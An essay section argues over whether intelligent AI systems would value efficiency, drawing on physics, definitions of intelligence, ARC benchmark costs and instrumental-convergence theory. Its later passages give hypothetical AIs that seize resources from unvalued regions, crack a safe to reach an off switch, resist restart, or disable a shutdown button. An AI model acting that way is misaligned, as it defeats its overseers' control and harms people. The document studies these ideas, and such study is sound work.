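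A computer can also avoid most erasures. It can keep all its intermediate results, copy out the answer, and then run the calculation backwards to restore its memory to its starting state. In principle, this requires energy only for setting up the input and writing the output, but the machine needs more memory and roughly twice as many steps. It still has to erase some bits, because errors occur and correcting them is irreversible.

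### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković apply this reasoning to a hypothetical civilisation that controls a large region of space and wants to do as much computation as possible. (Armstrong is the same researcher who tried to extend the orthogonality thesis to AIs that people could build.) The coldest place to put its waste heat is the background radiation left over from the early universe, now at about 3 K. This radiation cools as the universe expands, and in about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a minimum near 2.7 × 10^-30 K. By Landauer's bound, each joule would then be enough for about 10^30 times as many erasures as it is today. The mass of the Earth, turned into energy at that time, would support more computation than the whole observable universe could now.

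The best plan for such a civilisation seems to be to gather its fuel and go to sleep. Sandberg and colleagues call this the aestivation hypothesis, after animals that sleep through hot summers, and offer it as a possible reason we see no aliens.

Even after waking, the civilisation would do better to work slowly, because its waste heat would warm it. In the model, the number of erasures it can get from a fixed store of energy is inversely proportional to the fourth root of its power. Using the energy 10,000 times as fast would cut the total to a tenth. A civilisation running on the matter of a supercluster of galaxies at 10^-8 K could make about 10^93 erasures over 5.7 × 10^44 years. Near the temperature floor it could make 10^115, but it would have to wait 100 quadrillion years after each one to cool down.

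Whether a civilisation would wait to compute depends on its patience. If the value it places on computation falls by more than about 5% for each billion years of delay, it would rather use its energy now than save it for the coldest era. Sandberg and colleagues think advanced civilisations might avoid this problem by pausing their own minds, so that a trillion years would seem to pass in an instant. Without the temperature floor, waiting a little longer would always be worthwhile, and the civilisation might never start, like Wyeth and Hutter's agent that keeps postponing a reward because the reward keeps growing.

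Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that civilisations have no physical reason yet to wait for the universe to cool before computing. On their account, erasing bits uses up negentropy, the gap between a system's entropy and the most it could have. Erasing one bit of error takes one bit of negentropy, whatever the temperature of the background radiation. Sandberg and colleagues had assumed that the entropy must go into that radiation, but the universe has many other places to put it.

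Suppose the civilisation has two bodies at different temperatures. Heat flowing from the hotter to the colder can drive an engine that erases bits by moving their entropy into the colder body, until the temperatures are equal. The number of bits the engine can erase depends only on how far the two bodies were from equilibrium at the start, so the civilisation gains nothing by waiting. It would have reason to wait only after taking control of all the matter it could reach and using up every such temperature difference. Bennett and colleagues add that the cooling of the universe is, if anything, a further reason to seize as much matter as possible, including matter that would otherwise be useless.

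This is a strong objection to sleeping through the present era, but it doesn't remove the conflict between speed and energy. An engine of the kind Bennett and colleagues describe approaches its ideal efficiency only as its speed approaches zero, so a civilisation in a hurry would have to waste some of its negentropy.

### Which efficiency an agent would choose

No agent, then, can maximise speed and every kind of efficiency at once. Which it favours depends on its goals and how impatient it is. An AI with a fixed supply of energy and no deadline would calculate the most digits of pi by running slowly. If its hardware were going to fail next week, it would do better to run fast and waste some energy. If its only goal were to learn the trillionth digit as soon as possible, it would have no reason to save energy. AIs in these three situations could be equally good planners, even though they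 would differ greatly in how many digits they calculated per joule.

None of them would gain by choosing a plan that used more of one resource, and no less of any other, to get the same result. Economists call a plan Pareto-efficient if no alternative is better in one respect without being worse in another. But this standard rules out very little. All three set-ups in the table above are Pareto-efficient, so choosing between them requires deciding how many joules it is worth using to save a second.

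The claim that every intelligent AI values efficiency is incomplete unless it specifies which kind of efficiency. The most plausible answer is whichever kind matters for the AI's other goals, but then the value of efficiency depends on those goals. An AI that valued efficiency for its own sake would need a fixed way to weigh seconds, joules and bytes against one another, and physics does not determine one.

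### A measure of intelligence with no price on computation

The assumption that intelligence requires efficiency also depends on what intelligence is. *Universal Intelligence*, in which Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed one of the best-known formal measures, leaves computational cost out altogether. They had collected more than 70 definitions, and summed them up as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their formula, the intelligence of an agent π is

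Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward cannot exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

For example, if there were only two environments, one that took 3 bits to describe and one that took 10, their weights would be 1/8 and 1/1,024. An agent that earned 0.9 in the simple one and nothing in the complex one would score about 0.11. A specialist that earned a perfect 1 in the complex one and nothing in the simple one would score about 0.001. Legg and Hutter expect Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, to have a very low score for this reason.

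The formula has no term for time, energy or memory. The agent and the environment take turns, and the environment does not change while the agent is thinking. An agent that needs a million years for each move gets the same score as one that makes the same moves in a microsecond each.

AIXI, the ideal agent that several arguments for the orthogonality thesis rely on, has the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. At each step, AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, giving more weight to simpler ones. It then works out every way the future might go and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No machine could do this, partly because no program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity, K, of every environment. The most intelligent agent on this measure would therefore need infinite resources.

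Legg and Hutter considered definitions of intelligence that mention limited resources, and judged that mentioning them is "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if limits on computing are unavoidable, every real agent is subject to them, so the definition need not say so. If someone found a way around the limits, it would be odd to deny that the resulting, enormously powerful machines were intelligent. They also imagine a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a human. Few people would call the rat more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller.

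The rat example is a good argument against dividing ability by brain size, but a less persuasive one against considering time. If one person needs a year for a puzzle that another solves in a minute, most people will think the second is cleverer, and some intelligence tests have time limits for this reason. In ordinary usage, speed seems to count towards intelligence more readily than low energy use does.

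Their measure does reward one kind of efficiency, because an agent that learns from fewer observations can start earning sooner. But learning quickly and performing well in the end can conflict. In one of their examples, the first agent soon finds a way to earn 0.9 per step, while the second explores for 80 steps, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1 per step. After 100 steps the first agent is ahead, with about 90 to the second's 36, but after 1,000 steps the second is ahead, with about 936 to the first's 900.

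### Definitions that include limited resources

Other researchers think the purpose of intelligence is to cope with limits. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Pei Wang, who defines intelligence as a system's capacity to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. AIXI never runs short of computing power, so by this definition it has no intelligence. But Wang treats scarcity only as a condition of intelligence, so his definition doesn't imply that halving a machine's electricity use doubles its intelligence. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's definition, which Legg and Hutter quote, comes closer to implying this, since it describes intelligence as the optimal use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals.

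Yudkowsky likewise thinks of intelligence as optimisation relative to the resources used. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) explains two of Yudkowsky's terms. Optimisation power is an agent's ability to hit small targets in a large space of possibilities, and optimisation efficiency is how well the agent uses its computing resources. One can measure optimisation power in bits, based on how rarely a random choice would produce an outcome at least as good as the agent's. A plan among the best 1 in 1,024 represents 10 bits, and one among the best 1 in 1,048,576 represents 20.

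A program that tried plans at random and kept the best would need about a thousand attempts to reach 10 bits and about a million to reach 20. With enough time, it could match almost any planner. Someone who finds the 20-bit plan after considering a dozen candidates is doing something the random program isn't, but we can see the difference only by counting attempts. Yampolskiy defines intelligence on this basis as the ability to design algorithms more efficient than brute force.

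If intelligence were simply the ratio of optimization power to resources, a thermostat could score higher than any human, because it achieves one bit of optimization by picking the better of two settings with almost no computation. Yudkowsky avoids this by also requiring that intelligence work across many domains. The thermostat example still shows that efficiency alone is not enough, because a system must also be able to do something difficult.

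François Chollet, an AI researcher, builds in efficiency of another kind. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out the averaging over tasks and training histories, the contribution of each task is

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

Priors are what the system knew about the task at the start, and experience is the relevant new information it receives in training. Generalisation difficulty measures how much more the task demands than the simplest behaviour that worked in training. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a difficulty of 0.8, and both have priors of 0.1. If one needs 0.3 units of experience and the other 0.7, their ratios of difficulty to priors plus experience are 2 and 1, so the faster learner counts as twice as intelligent on that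 task.

The denominator of Chollet's formula contains only information, so a system that learned a game from one example after a thousand years of calculation would outscore one that needed two examples but only one second. Chollet discusses computation, time, energy and risk as separate factors that researchers could add to the formula for particular purposes. He also says that his definition is not the only valid one. The dialogue in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) includes a similar reservation, that efficient learning is surely a sign of intelligence but the everyday notion probably covers more.

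These definitions differ on whether intelligence includes efficiency, and those that include it measure different kinds. An AI could be highly intelligent by Chollet's standard while wasting electricity, or by Legg and Hutter's while taking centuries over every move. The argument's second premise is most plausible when the environment imposes a deadline. The AI must then be fast enough to meet it, but it doesn't have to be any faster or use resources efficiently.

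### Actions and dollars in the ARC tests

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs a series of tests based on his definition. In the newest, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), an AI plays unfamiliar games without being told the rules or how to win. The foundation defines intelligence as efficiency and lists data, time, computation and risk among the resources an agent might save, but it measures efficiency only by the number of actions the agent takes. If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions and the AI takes 100, it scores (10/100)², or 1%. Reasoning between actions doesn't count towards the score, so an AI could think for a week before each one without lowering it.

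The ARC Prize Foundation reports monetary cost separately. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots each system's score against its cost per task and describes the relationship as a key measure of efficiency.

A model can be more efficient than people in actions and far less efficient in money. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best models scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September, Astra had scored 99.9% in a set-up that let it reuse its earlier reasoning. In the same set-up, on its highest reasoning setting, it took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. But the 99.9% run cost nearly $19,000, or about $340 for each of 55 games. Human testers received about $13 per game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. ARC Prize also estimated that the energy a player's brain uses during a game would cost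 less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. This last comparison is rough, since the price of running a model covers hardware and much else besides power.

Thinking less doesn't always save money either. When the model had to rely on its own notes, its run on the highest reasoning setting cost about $26,000 and scored 62.7%, while its run with reasoning switched off cost almost $50,000 and scored 35.2%. Presumably the model made so many more bad moves without reasoning that the extra moves cost more than it saved on each one.

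By November 2026, ARC Prize listed a score of 100% for Astra's successor, GPT-6.2, and scores above 97% for models from Google and Anthropic. At that level, cost distinguishes the leading systems better than the number of actions does. On the earlier ARC tests, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems of similar accuracy differed in cost efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. The winning entry in the foundation's 2025 competition scored only 24% on the second version of the test, but *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) puts its computing cost at just $0.20 per task.

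Dollars are a convenient common unit for time, energy and hardware, but dollar costs also depend on market prices. If the price of electricity or chips falls, a model's cost per task can fall without any change in how the model works or in its goals.

### From being efficient to wanting efficiency

Even if a definition like Kurzweil's is right, and nothing counts as intelligent unless it uses its resources well, that would only make every intelligent AI efficient. It wouldn't mean that every intelligent AI *wants* to be efficient, just as bachelors are unmarried by definition but many want to marry.

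A pocket calculator multiplies faster than any mathematician and has no desires. A sprinter might run 100 metres in ten seconds but hate running and train only to keep her scholarship. Someone with a stopwatch could measure both speeds without learning anything about what either of them wants.

Chollet's definition has the same gap. He assumes that a system's goal is to produce skilful programs, and says he does not try to model why it should pursue that goal. His full formula also weights tasks by importance, but the evaluators choose the weights, and the system need not share their priorities. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes this kind of definition as independent of whether a system sets its own goals.

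When the ARC games were released, the standard instructions told a model that it was playing a game and that its goal was to win. They did not ask it to use few actions, although the score depended on that. According to ARC Prize, once leading models have worked out how a game functions, they generally use about as few actions as people do. This may be a by-product of understanding the game, or it may come from training that favoured short solutions or from something more like a preference for them, and the score is the same in each case.

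Designers can set in advance how long a system deliberates, for example by having a chess program think for two seconds before every move. An agent that must decide this for itself has to estimate what its time is worth, but for the pi calculator that estimate could just be the number of digits it would lose by thinking longer.

One could define intelligence so that nothing counts as intelligent unless it wants efficiency for its own sake. Any intelligent machine would then have to value efficiency, but only by definition. A machine without that desire could still make the same predictions and plans as one that had it, and calculate as many digits of pi per joule.

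## Why most goals give a reason to be efficient, and when they do not

An AI whose only goal is to calculate pi has a reason to save electricity, because it can use whatever it saves to calculate more digits. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued more generally that, whatever their makers had built them to do, systems able to improve themselves would develop four "drives": efficiency, self-preservation, the acquisition of resources, and creativity.

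The argument starts from physics. All computing and building takes space, time, matter and free energy, which is energy in a form that can do work. Omohundro, in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, describes a rational agent as a device for converting these resources into expected utility, after an old joke in which programmers convert pizza into code. If the agent finds a way to do the same work with less, it can use the remainder to do more. It makes no difference whether the agent wants money, world peace or proofs of theorems. (Omohundro expects self-improving systems to become rational in this sense, partly because circular preferences and similar flaws would waste their resources.)

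*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to win chess games against good opponents. The robot has a reason to improve its search algorithm, because it could then win more games on the same hardware. The improvement uses resources only once but helps for the rest of the robot's life, so the robot should make it early.

But the pi calculator should not make every improvement. Suppose it produces a million digits a day, and could make its program 10% faster by stopping for ten days to rewrite it. If its hardware will last 1,000 days, the rewrite raises its total from 1,000 million digits to 1,089 million. If the hardware will last only 100 days, the rewrite lowers the total from 100 million to 99 million. The rewrite raises the total only if the hardware will last more than 110 days.

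Omohundro expects the efficiency drive to lead to data compression, reversible computing and machines built with atomic precision. It would also affect how a system stores memories. An agent would keep a full memory of something about tigers that might save its life, but it would compress less useful memories, merge others into a general summary, and forget those that could never affect a decision.

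*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) defines drives as tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. An agent whose goal conflicts with efficiency can follow the goal instead, but Omohundro adds that ignoring a drive has an economic cost.

### Sharing out a limited resource

How much an agent should care about a resource depends on what the agent could do with a little more of it. Omohundro gives the example of designing a human body, which has limited room for a heart and lungs. If a slightly larger heart would help the body more than slightly smaller lungs would harm it, the designer should move space from the lungs to the heart. In the best design, no such transfer would help.

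In mathematical terms, an agent has a total amount R of some resource and gives amounts x1, ..., xn to its n parts. It wants to make its utility U(x1, ..., xn) as large as possible while keeping x1 + ... + xn = R. The standard method, which comes from the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, is to introduce a number λ and look for the point where

U(x1, ..., xn) − λ(x1 + ... + xn − R)

stops changing when any one of the amounts changes slightly. Setting the derivative for each part to zero gives

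∂U/∂x1 = ∂U/∂x2 = ... = ∂U/∂xn = λ.

The term ∂U/∂xi is the marginal gain from part i, the extra utility per extra unit of the resource. At the optimum, all the marginal gains are equal. Omohundro calls this the resource balance principle and applies it to dividing hardware between memory and processing, and to deciding which concepts in a language should get short words.

Economists call λ the shadow price of the resource. It is the utility the agent would gain from one more unit, whichever part gets it, since the marginal gains are all the same.

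Suppose the pi calculator has 100 kilowatt-hours to divide between two computers. Given x kilowatt-hours, the first produces 40√x million digits and the second 30√x million, so their marginal gains are 20/√x and 15/√x million digits per kilowatt-hour. The AI produces the most digits when these gains are equal, which happens when the first computer gets 64 kilowatt-hours and the second 36, for a total of 500 million digits. Both marginal gains are then 2.5 million digits per kilowatt-hour, which is the shadow price of electricity. With 101 kilowatt-hours, the AI could produce about 502.5 million digits.

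(The rule needs diminishing returns. If each computer produced x² digits, an equal split would also equalise the marginal gains, but it would be the worst division, and the AI should give everything to one computer. A part whose first unit would add less than λ should get nothing at all.)

This number is the only sense in which the argument shows that the AI values efficiency. The AI will give up as many as 2.5 million digits to save a kilowatt-hour, but no more. Nothing in U rewards thrift. The shadow price comes from how many digits electricity can produce and from the AI wanting digits. If the AI wanted only digits from the first computer, it would give that computer all the electricity, and the shadow price would fall to 2 million digits. If it wanted something that electricity could not help with, the shadow price would be zero.

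Shadow prices also determine how to weigh one kind of efficiency against another, which physics alone does not. If an extra hour is worth 10 million digits and an extra kilowatt-hour 2.5 million, the AI should be willing to use up to four kilowatt-hours to save an hour. An AI with different goals or hardware would trade them at a different rate.

Omohundro remarks that an AI loses something by ignoring a drive, and the example shows how much. Suppose the AI's makers gave it a second final goal, to treat its two computers equally. If that goal were strong enough, the AI would give each computer 50 kilowatt-hours and produce about 495 million digits. It would lose 5 million digits, but this would not be a mistake, because equal treatment is also one of its final goals.

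### Improvements that cost too much

Bostrom includes a similar idea, "technological perfection", in his list of instrumental goals that many agents would share. He writes that better technology, at its simplest, means more efficient ways of turning given inputs into outputs the agent values. A software agent might want faster algorithms for the same hardware, and an agent that builds things might want to build them more quickly and reliably, with less energy and cheaper materials.

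Bostrom weighs these benefits against the effort and expense of obtaining a technology, learning to use it and fitting it in with existing equipment. He also points out that a more efficient technology can still be bad for a particular agent. Mechanical looms made textile production more efficient, but the handloom weavers who opposed them expected their skills to become worthless, so they may have had good instrumental reasons to resist.

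Even a superintelligence with no rivals might decline to develop a technology. It might have no use for the technology, discount the future too heavily for the investment to be worthwhile, or fear that the technology would make its own government less stable.

The same applies to improvements in thinking. An agent with reliable expert advisers may need little knowledge of its own, and may prefer to have less if knowledge takes up time and storage. Bostrom's example is the larva of the sea squirt, a marine animal. The larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. Efficiency here favors less intelligence, because a large brain is wasteful for an animal that will never move again.

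Bostrom thinks an agent has an instrumental reason to delete part of its utility function if that part takes a lot of storage and is very unlikely to matter. Efficiency can therefore give an agent a reason to change its own goals, which is an exception to the rule that agents protect them. For example, a pi calculator might delete a long set of instructions about what to do if it were ever put in charge of a bakery.

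### When to stop thinking

Thinking takes time too, so an agent that must choose how long to think has to weigh the benefits of more thought against the harm of delay. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a theory of this choice around 1990, as part of the study of metareasoning, or reasoning about reasoning. On their account, a computation is valuable because it might change what the agent does. Its value is the expected utility of the action the agent would choose afterwards, minus the expected utility of the action it would choose now, minus the utility lost through the delay.

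Suppose the pi calculator has two programs. Program A will produce 1,000 digits. Program B is equally likely to produce 800 or 1,600, so its expected output is 1,200. Without further thought, the AI would run B. But a test would reveal how good B is, and the AI could switch to A if the result was bad. The expected output after the test is

1/2 × 1,600 + 1/2 × 1,000 = 1,300 digits.

The test is therefore worth 100 digits, and the AI should run it only if the delay would reduce its output by fewer than 100 digits. If program A could produce only 700 digits, the AI would run B whatever the test showed, so the test would be worth nothing.

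Often an agent can keep improving an answer gradually. Say that after t seconds of thought the quality of its answer is

100(1 − e^(−t/10)),

and that each second costs c units of quality. At first, thinking improves the answer by 10 units per second, but after t seconds the rate has fallen to 10e^(−t/10). The agent should stop when this equals c, which happens at

t = 10 ln(10/c).

If c is 10 or more, the agent should not think at all. The last column of the table shows how much it would gain from a processor twice as fast, if it chose the best stopping time for each processor.

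| Cost per second | Thinking time | Quality of answer | Quality minus cost | Gain from doubling speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 seconds | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| 1 | 23 seconds | 90 | 67 | 13 |
| 0.1 | 46 seconds | 99 | 94 | 2.5 |
| 0 | no stopping point | approaches 100 | approaches 100 | 0 |

The agents in these four rows are equally good at thinking. They differ only in how much they lose with each passing second, which determines how long they think and how much they would give up for a faster processor. The agent in the last row has no reason to want a faster processor, since it can already get as close to a perfect answer as it likes. Similarly, the same doctor can value time very differently when treating a bleeding patient than when planning next year's check-ups.

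Estimating the value of a computation also takes computation, so an agent that analysed every decision about whether to think would never get to the original problem. Russell and Wefald proposed approximations that take little computation, such as considering only the next step of thought and assuming that the agent will act straight after it. This can go wrong when two steps would change the decision only if the agent took both. An agent that uses such approximations will sometimes stop thinking too soon, but it doesn't need a new final goal to use them.

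### Free resources and finished goals

If an agent's reasons to save time and energy come from its goals and circumstances, some goals and circumstances should give it no reason to save one or the other. For example, a tenant whose rent includes heating may leave the windows open in January. An AI with more free electricity than it could ever use would have no reason to save any, although it might still want to be fast. An AI that wanted to know the trillionth digit of pi, and did not care when it found out, would have no reason to hurry unless it might break down before then.

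Even an agent that has finished its task can have a reason to acquire resources. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they all meet the specifications. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but as long as the agent had nothing better to do, it would go on checking and acquiring resources for more checks.

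Suppose there is a 1% chance that the agent has made a mistake, and that each check would find and correct 90% of any remaining mistakes. The first check raises the chance of success by 0.009, the second by 0.0009, and so on, with the gain never reaching zero. An agent that counts success as 1 and failure as 0 will keep checking forever if checks subtract nothing from its utility, but will stop after four if each one subtracts even 0.000001.

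This agent is following its utility function exactly, though most people would call it wasteful. To stop it, an engineer would have to give it another use for the resources or make its utility function penalize using them. If its energy were limited, the agent would look for checks that use less energy, because it could then run more of them. It would have no reason to do so if it had unlimited free energy and unlimited time.

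Some situations give an AI a reason to be inefficient. Suppose the pi calculator's owners set its electricity allowance each month to whatever it used the month before. If it saves electricity in a quiet month, it will have less in a busy one, so it has a reason to leave the heaters on. Speed can also be a disadvantage. Websites deliberately use slow programs to scramble passwords, because a thief who steals the scrambled list needs far longer to test each guess. An AI that wanted to protect the passwords would choose a slow program for the same reason.

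### A proof about taking resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned part of Omohundro's argument into theorems. In their model, the universe consists of separate regions. At each step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and acts in each one, and some actions require certain resources. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it gives to the regions' final states, and it always finds the best possible strategy.

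The theorems are about a region whose state the agent does not care about. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a way of acting there a "cheap lunch" if it uses up none of the agent's resources and produces new ones. A cheap lunch can require resources up front, as solar panels do, provided that the agent gets them back.

If a cheap lunch is compatible with one of the agent's best strategies, then at least one best strategy takes resources from the region, though another may leave the region alone. But if the agent could do better elsewhere with the new resources than without them, every best strategy takes resources from the region. This holds even if the agent cares a little about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there.

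Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the result with a toy world in which every region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, and can spend a unit to change a 0 to a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose it cares about a region containing 000 but not about another containing 101. Using only the first region, it can burn one bit and set another to 1, scoring 1. If it instead burns all three bits of the second region, it can turn 000 into 111 and score 3.

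The proofs are short, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that anyone who finds Omohundro's argument obvious will find the theorems trivial. Much of the conclusion is already in the assumption that a "cheap lunch" exists, meaning an action that recovers the resources it uses. Whether a real action does this is an empirical question that cannot be settled within the model.

The model is about acquiring resources, but it bears on efficiency because Benson-Tilsen and Soares count technology as a resource, so a faster algorithm could be one of the resources the agent acquires. If finding the algorithm used up no resources on net and made a better result possible, every best strategy would include finding it or obtaining some other resource from the same region.

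However, the model gives the agent no reason to be quick, because only the final state counts. An agent that reaches 111 in three steps does no better than one that takes three million. Such an agent would strip a region of its energy but be indifferent to how long that took. Planning takes no time or computing power either, since the agent simply has the best strategy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that real agents could only approximate this, and suggest that a model of limited agents might reveal further shared goals, such as acquiring computing power.

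### Useful to have and rational to pursue

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects that arguments like Bostrom's confuse what would be useful for an agent to have with what would be rational for it to pursue. Being a billionaire would help Gallow in many ways, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he does not value the wealth more than the time it would take.

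Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. If Sia stopped to improve its mind or develop new technology, the milk would arrive later. This is an awkward case for the efficiency drive, because Sia cares about speed more than almost any other agent, and that is why it should not spend time making itself faster.

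Bostrom could accept the example, since he says that agents must weigh the benefits of technology against its costs. But he infers that many intelligent agents are *likely* to pursue the goals on his list, and this inference depends on how often the benefits outweigh the costs. Gallow argues that we can't simply assume the costs would be lower for a superintelligence, because a cost is something an agent does not want, and the orthogonality thesis is supposed to leave open what a superintelligence wants.

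To test the inference, Gallow picks Sia's desires at random, giving each possible way for the world to turn out a random score, with no outcome favoured in advance. He then proves that for any two options in a one-off decision, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second. This is because every possible Sia that wants as many digits of pi as possible has an equally likely mirror image that wants as few as possible, so if the first chooses the faster program, its mirror image chooses the slower one for the same reason.

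Gallow does find three biases. Sia is more likely to choose options that leave less to chance, options that keep its desires the same, and options that lead to more choices later. The first bias counts slightly against self-improvement, since Sia may not be able to predict what it would do with an improved mind.

The last bias somewhat favours efficiency. Suppose Sia can run a wasteful program that drains its battery, or an efficient one that leaves enough power to transmit the result if it wants to. There are three possible outcomes: the wasteful program without a transmission, the efficient one without a transmission, and the efficient one with a transmission. If Sia's desires for these outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be its favourite, so Sia will choose the efficient program with probability 2/3. If the efficient program allowed ten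 outcomes instead of two, the probability would be 10/11. If the saved power had no use, the probability would be 1/2.

In a partial reply to Gallow, Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* shows that the case for convergence is stronger if agents care only about results, not how they get them. Tarsney also considers agents with random goals. Such an agent is more likely to choose one position over another if the first offers every prospect the second does and some more. If the first widens the agent's prospects in every direction, as more energy or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

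In the battery example, a Sia that did not care which program ran could stay silent with either program but could transmit only with the economical one. If it wanted to transmit, it would choose the economical program. If it preferred silence, it would be indifferent between the programs and might choose at random. The probability that it chooses the economical program is then 3/4, not 2/3.

Gallow pointed out that it is trivial to say abilities are useful when gaining them requires no sacrifice, because the same is true of birthday candles. Tarsney replies that his results also show when agents will accept some sacrifice or risk to widen their options. But he concedes that in most real choices, each option offers possibilities that the other lacks. Improving an algorithm is usually such a choice, since it takes time that the agent could have used for something else.

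Random desires may not be the right test, either. Half of all random agents would prefer that fewer digits of pi be computed, but hardly anyone would build such an agent. Gallow assumes random desires for the sake of argument, but notes that an AI trained for a task may be more likely to want to perform that task than to want any of the countless alternatives. If engineers build AIs to produce things, many of those AIs will have goals that electricity and processor time can help them achieve. So Gallow's result is a better argument against claims about all possible minds than against predictions about the AIs people are likely to build.

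One of the biases Gallow found is itself disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that agents usually have several goals. Money would help him achieve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Likewise, an AI that wanted to calculate digits of pi and also to keep its engineers safe might refuse to save power by switching off the fire alarms.

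Thorstad mainly criticizes the argument that AIs will seize power over humanity. He says this argument requires many agents to seek power to a catastrophic degree, not just to seek some. Degree matters for efficiency too, because the shadow price of a resource limits how much an agent has reason to give up to save it. A pi calculator that could turn a kilowatt-hour into 2.5 million digits would have a reason to save one, but not if doing so meant computing 3 million fewer digits.

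## Whether a system could want efficiency for its own sake, or want waste

The pi calculator saves electricity only because it can use it to compute more digits. Another machine might want to save electricity or computation even when the savings were useless, and a stranger one might want to use up as much as it could. If more or less any final goal is compatible with high intelligence, both machines should be possible. The easiest way to check this is to imagine them in detail.

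### A thrifty machine and one that wants to stop

Suppose a machine wants to calculate a million digits of pi correctly in as few operations as possible. If the number of operations only breaks ties between equally reliable methods, it would almost never affect what the machine does. One more check nearly always makes an error slightly less likely, and the machine would put that above saving operations, so it would keep checking, like Bostrom's maker of 32 paperclips.

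To save computation in practice, the machine needs a utility function that weighs accuracy against the number of operations. Its utility could be 1 for correct digits and 0 for wrong ones, minus a small amount c for each operation. If c is one trillionth, a check that takes a billion operations lowers utility by 0.001. The machine will run the check if this raises the chance of success by one percentage point, but not if the increase is only a hundredth of a point.

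What the machine does also depends on which operations count. Suppose it knows a method that takes 10 billion operations, and could find one that takes 9 billion by searching for 2 billion. If planning counts, it will use the method it knows. If only the final calculation counts, it will search, then search again for something even shorter, and it might use a trillion operations on planning to save a thousand. Both goals are coherent, and a machine with either could be an excellent planner. A large penalty per operation would hamper it more. If c were one billionth, the calculation would subtract 10 units of utility and add at most 1, so the machine would never start.

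Another hypothetical AI would have no digits to produce and would want only to compute less. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists an AI that wants to use as few resources as possible among the "pathological cases" that may not pursue the usual instrumental goals. Such an AI would switch itself off if it could. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, the philosophers Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose building something close to this AI as a safety measure. Their AI would have shutdown as its only final goal, and they suggest that one could define shutdown as using less than a certain amount of computation. The makers would put obstacles between the AI and its off switch, and remove them once it had done some useful work.

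Suppose the minimiser performs a trillion operations a second and its off switch is in a locked safe. Cracking the safe would take an hour, or 3.6 × 10^15 operations. If it does nothing, its makers will leave it running for a year, or about 3 × 10^19 operations, so it will crack the safe. If it couldn't open the safe, and its makers promised to switch it off after a day of calculating pi, it would calculate pi for a day, and an observer might wrongly conclude that it valued mathematics.

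The goal of minimising computation is also coherent, but it is incomplete until someone specifies whose computation counts and for how long. If all the computation in the world counts, the minimiser has a reason to keep running until it has destroyed other computers. If its makers plan to restart it, it has a reason to stop them. Goldstein and Robinson worry that an AI that regarded all its copies as itself might try to destroy the world to get rid of them. They also point out that an AI trained to press a shutdown button might come to care about pressing the button, and disable the button so that pressing it wouldn't shut the AI down.

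The minimiser is safer than the paperclip maker in one respect. The paperclip maker can always doubt whether it has made 32 paperclips, and so keep checking. As Goldstein and Robinson observe, a machine wondering whether it has shut down can be sure that it hasn't, and once it has shut down, it can't keep checking.

The minimiser could be highly intelligent while it ran, and the safe would give it a use for its intelligence. Without obstacles, though, a machine that never thought at all would serve its goal best, and in that respect the minimiser resembles a mind that wants to be stupid.

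### Indifference and waste

The pi calculator is indifferent to computation in that it would give up nothing to save an operation that could never yield another digit. It still takes computation into account when it plans, because slow methods can reduce its output. A machine that values saving computation for its own sake has the same reason to avoid those methods, so an indifferent machine can be just as intelligent.

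A machine that wanted waste would be less familiar. One example is a "cycle burner", whose only goal is to use as many processor cycles as possible, where a cycle is one tick of a chip's clock. Running an empty loop would serve that goal as well as proving the Riemann hypothesis. Anyone who wanted the chip to compute digits would consider all those cycles wasted.

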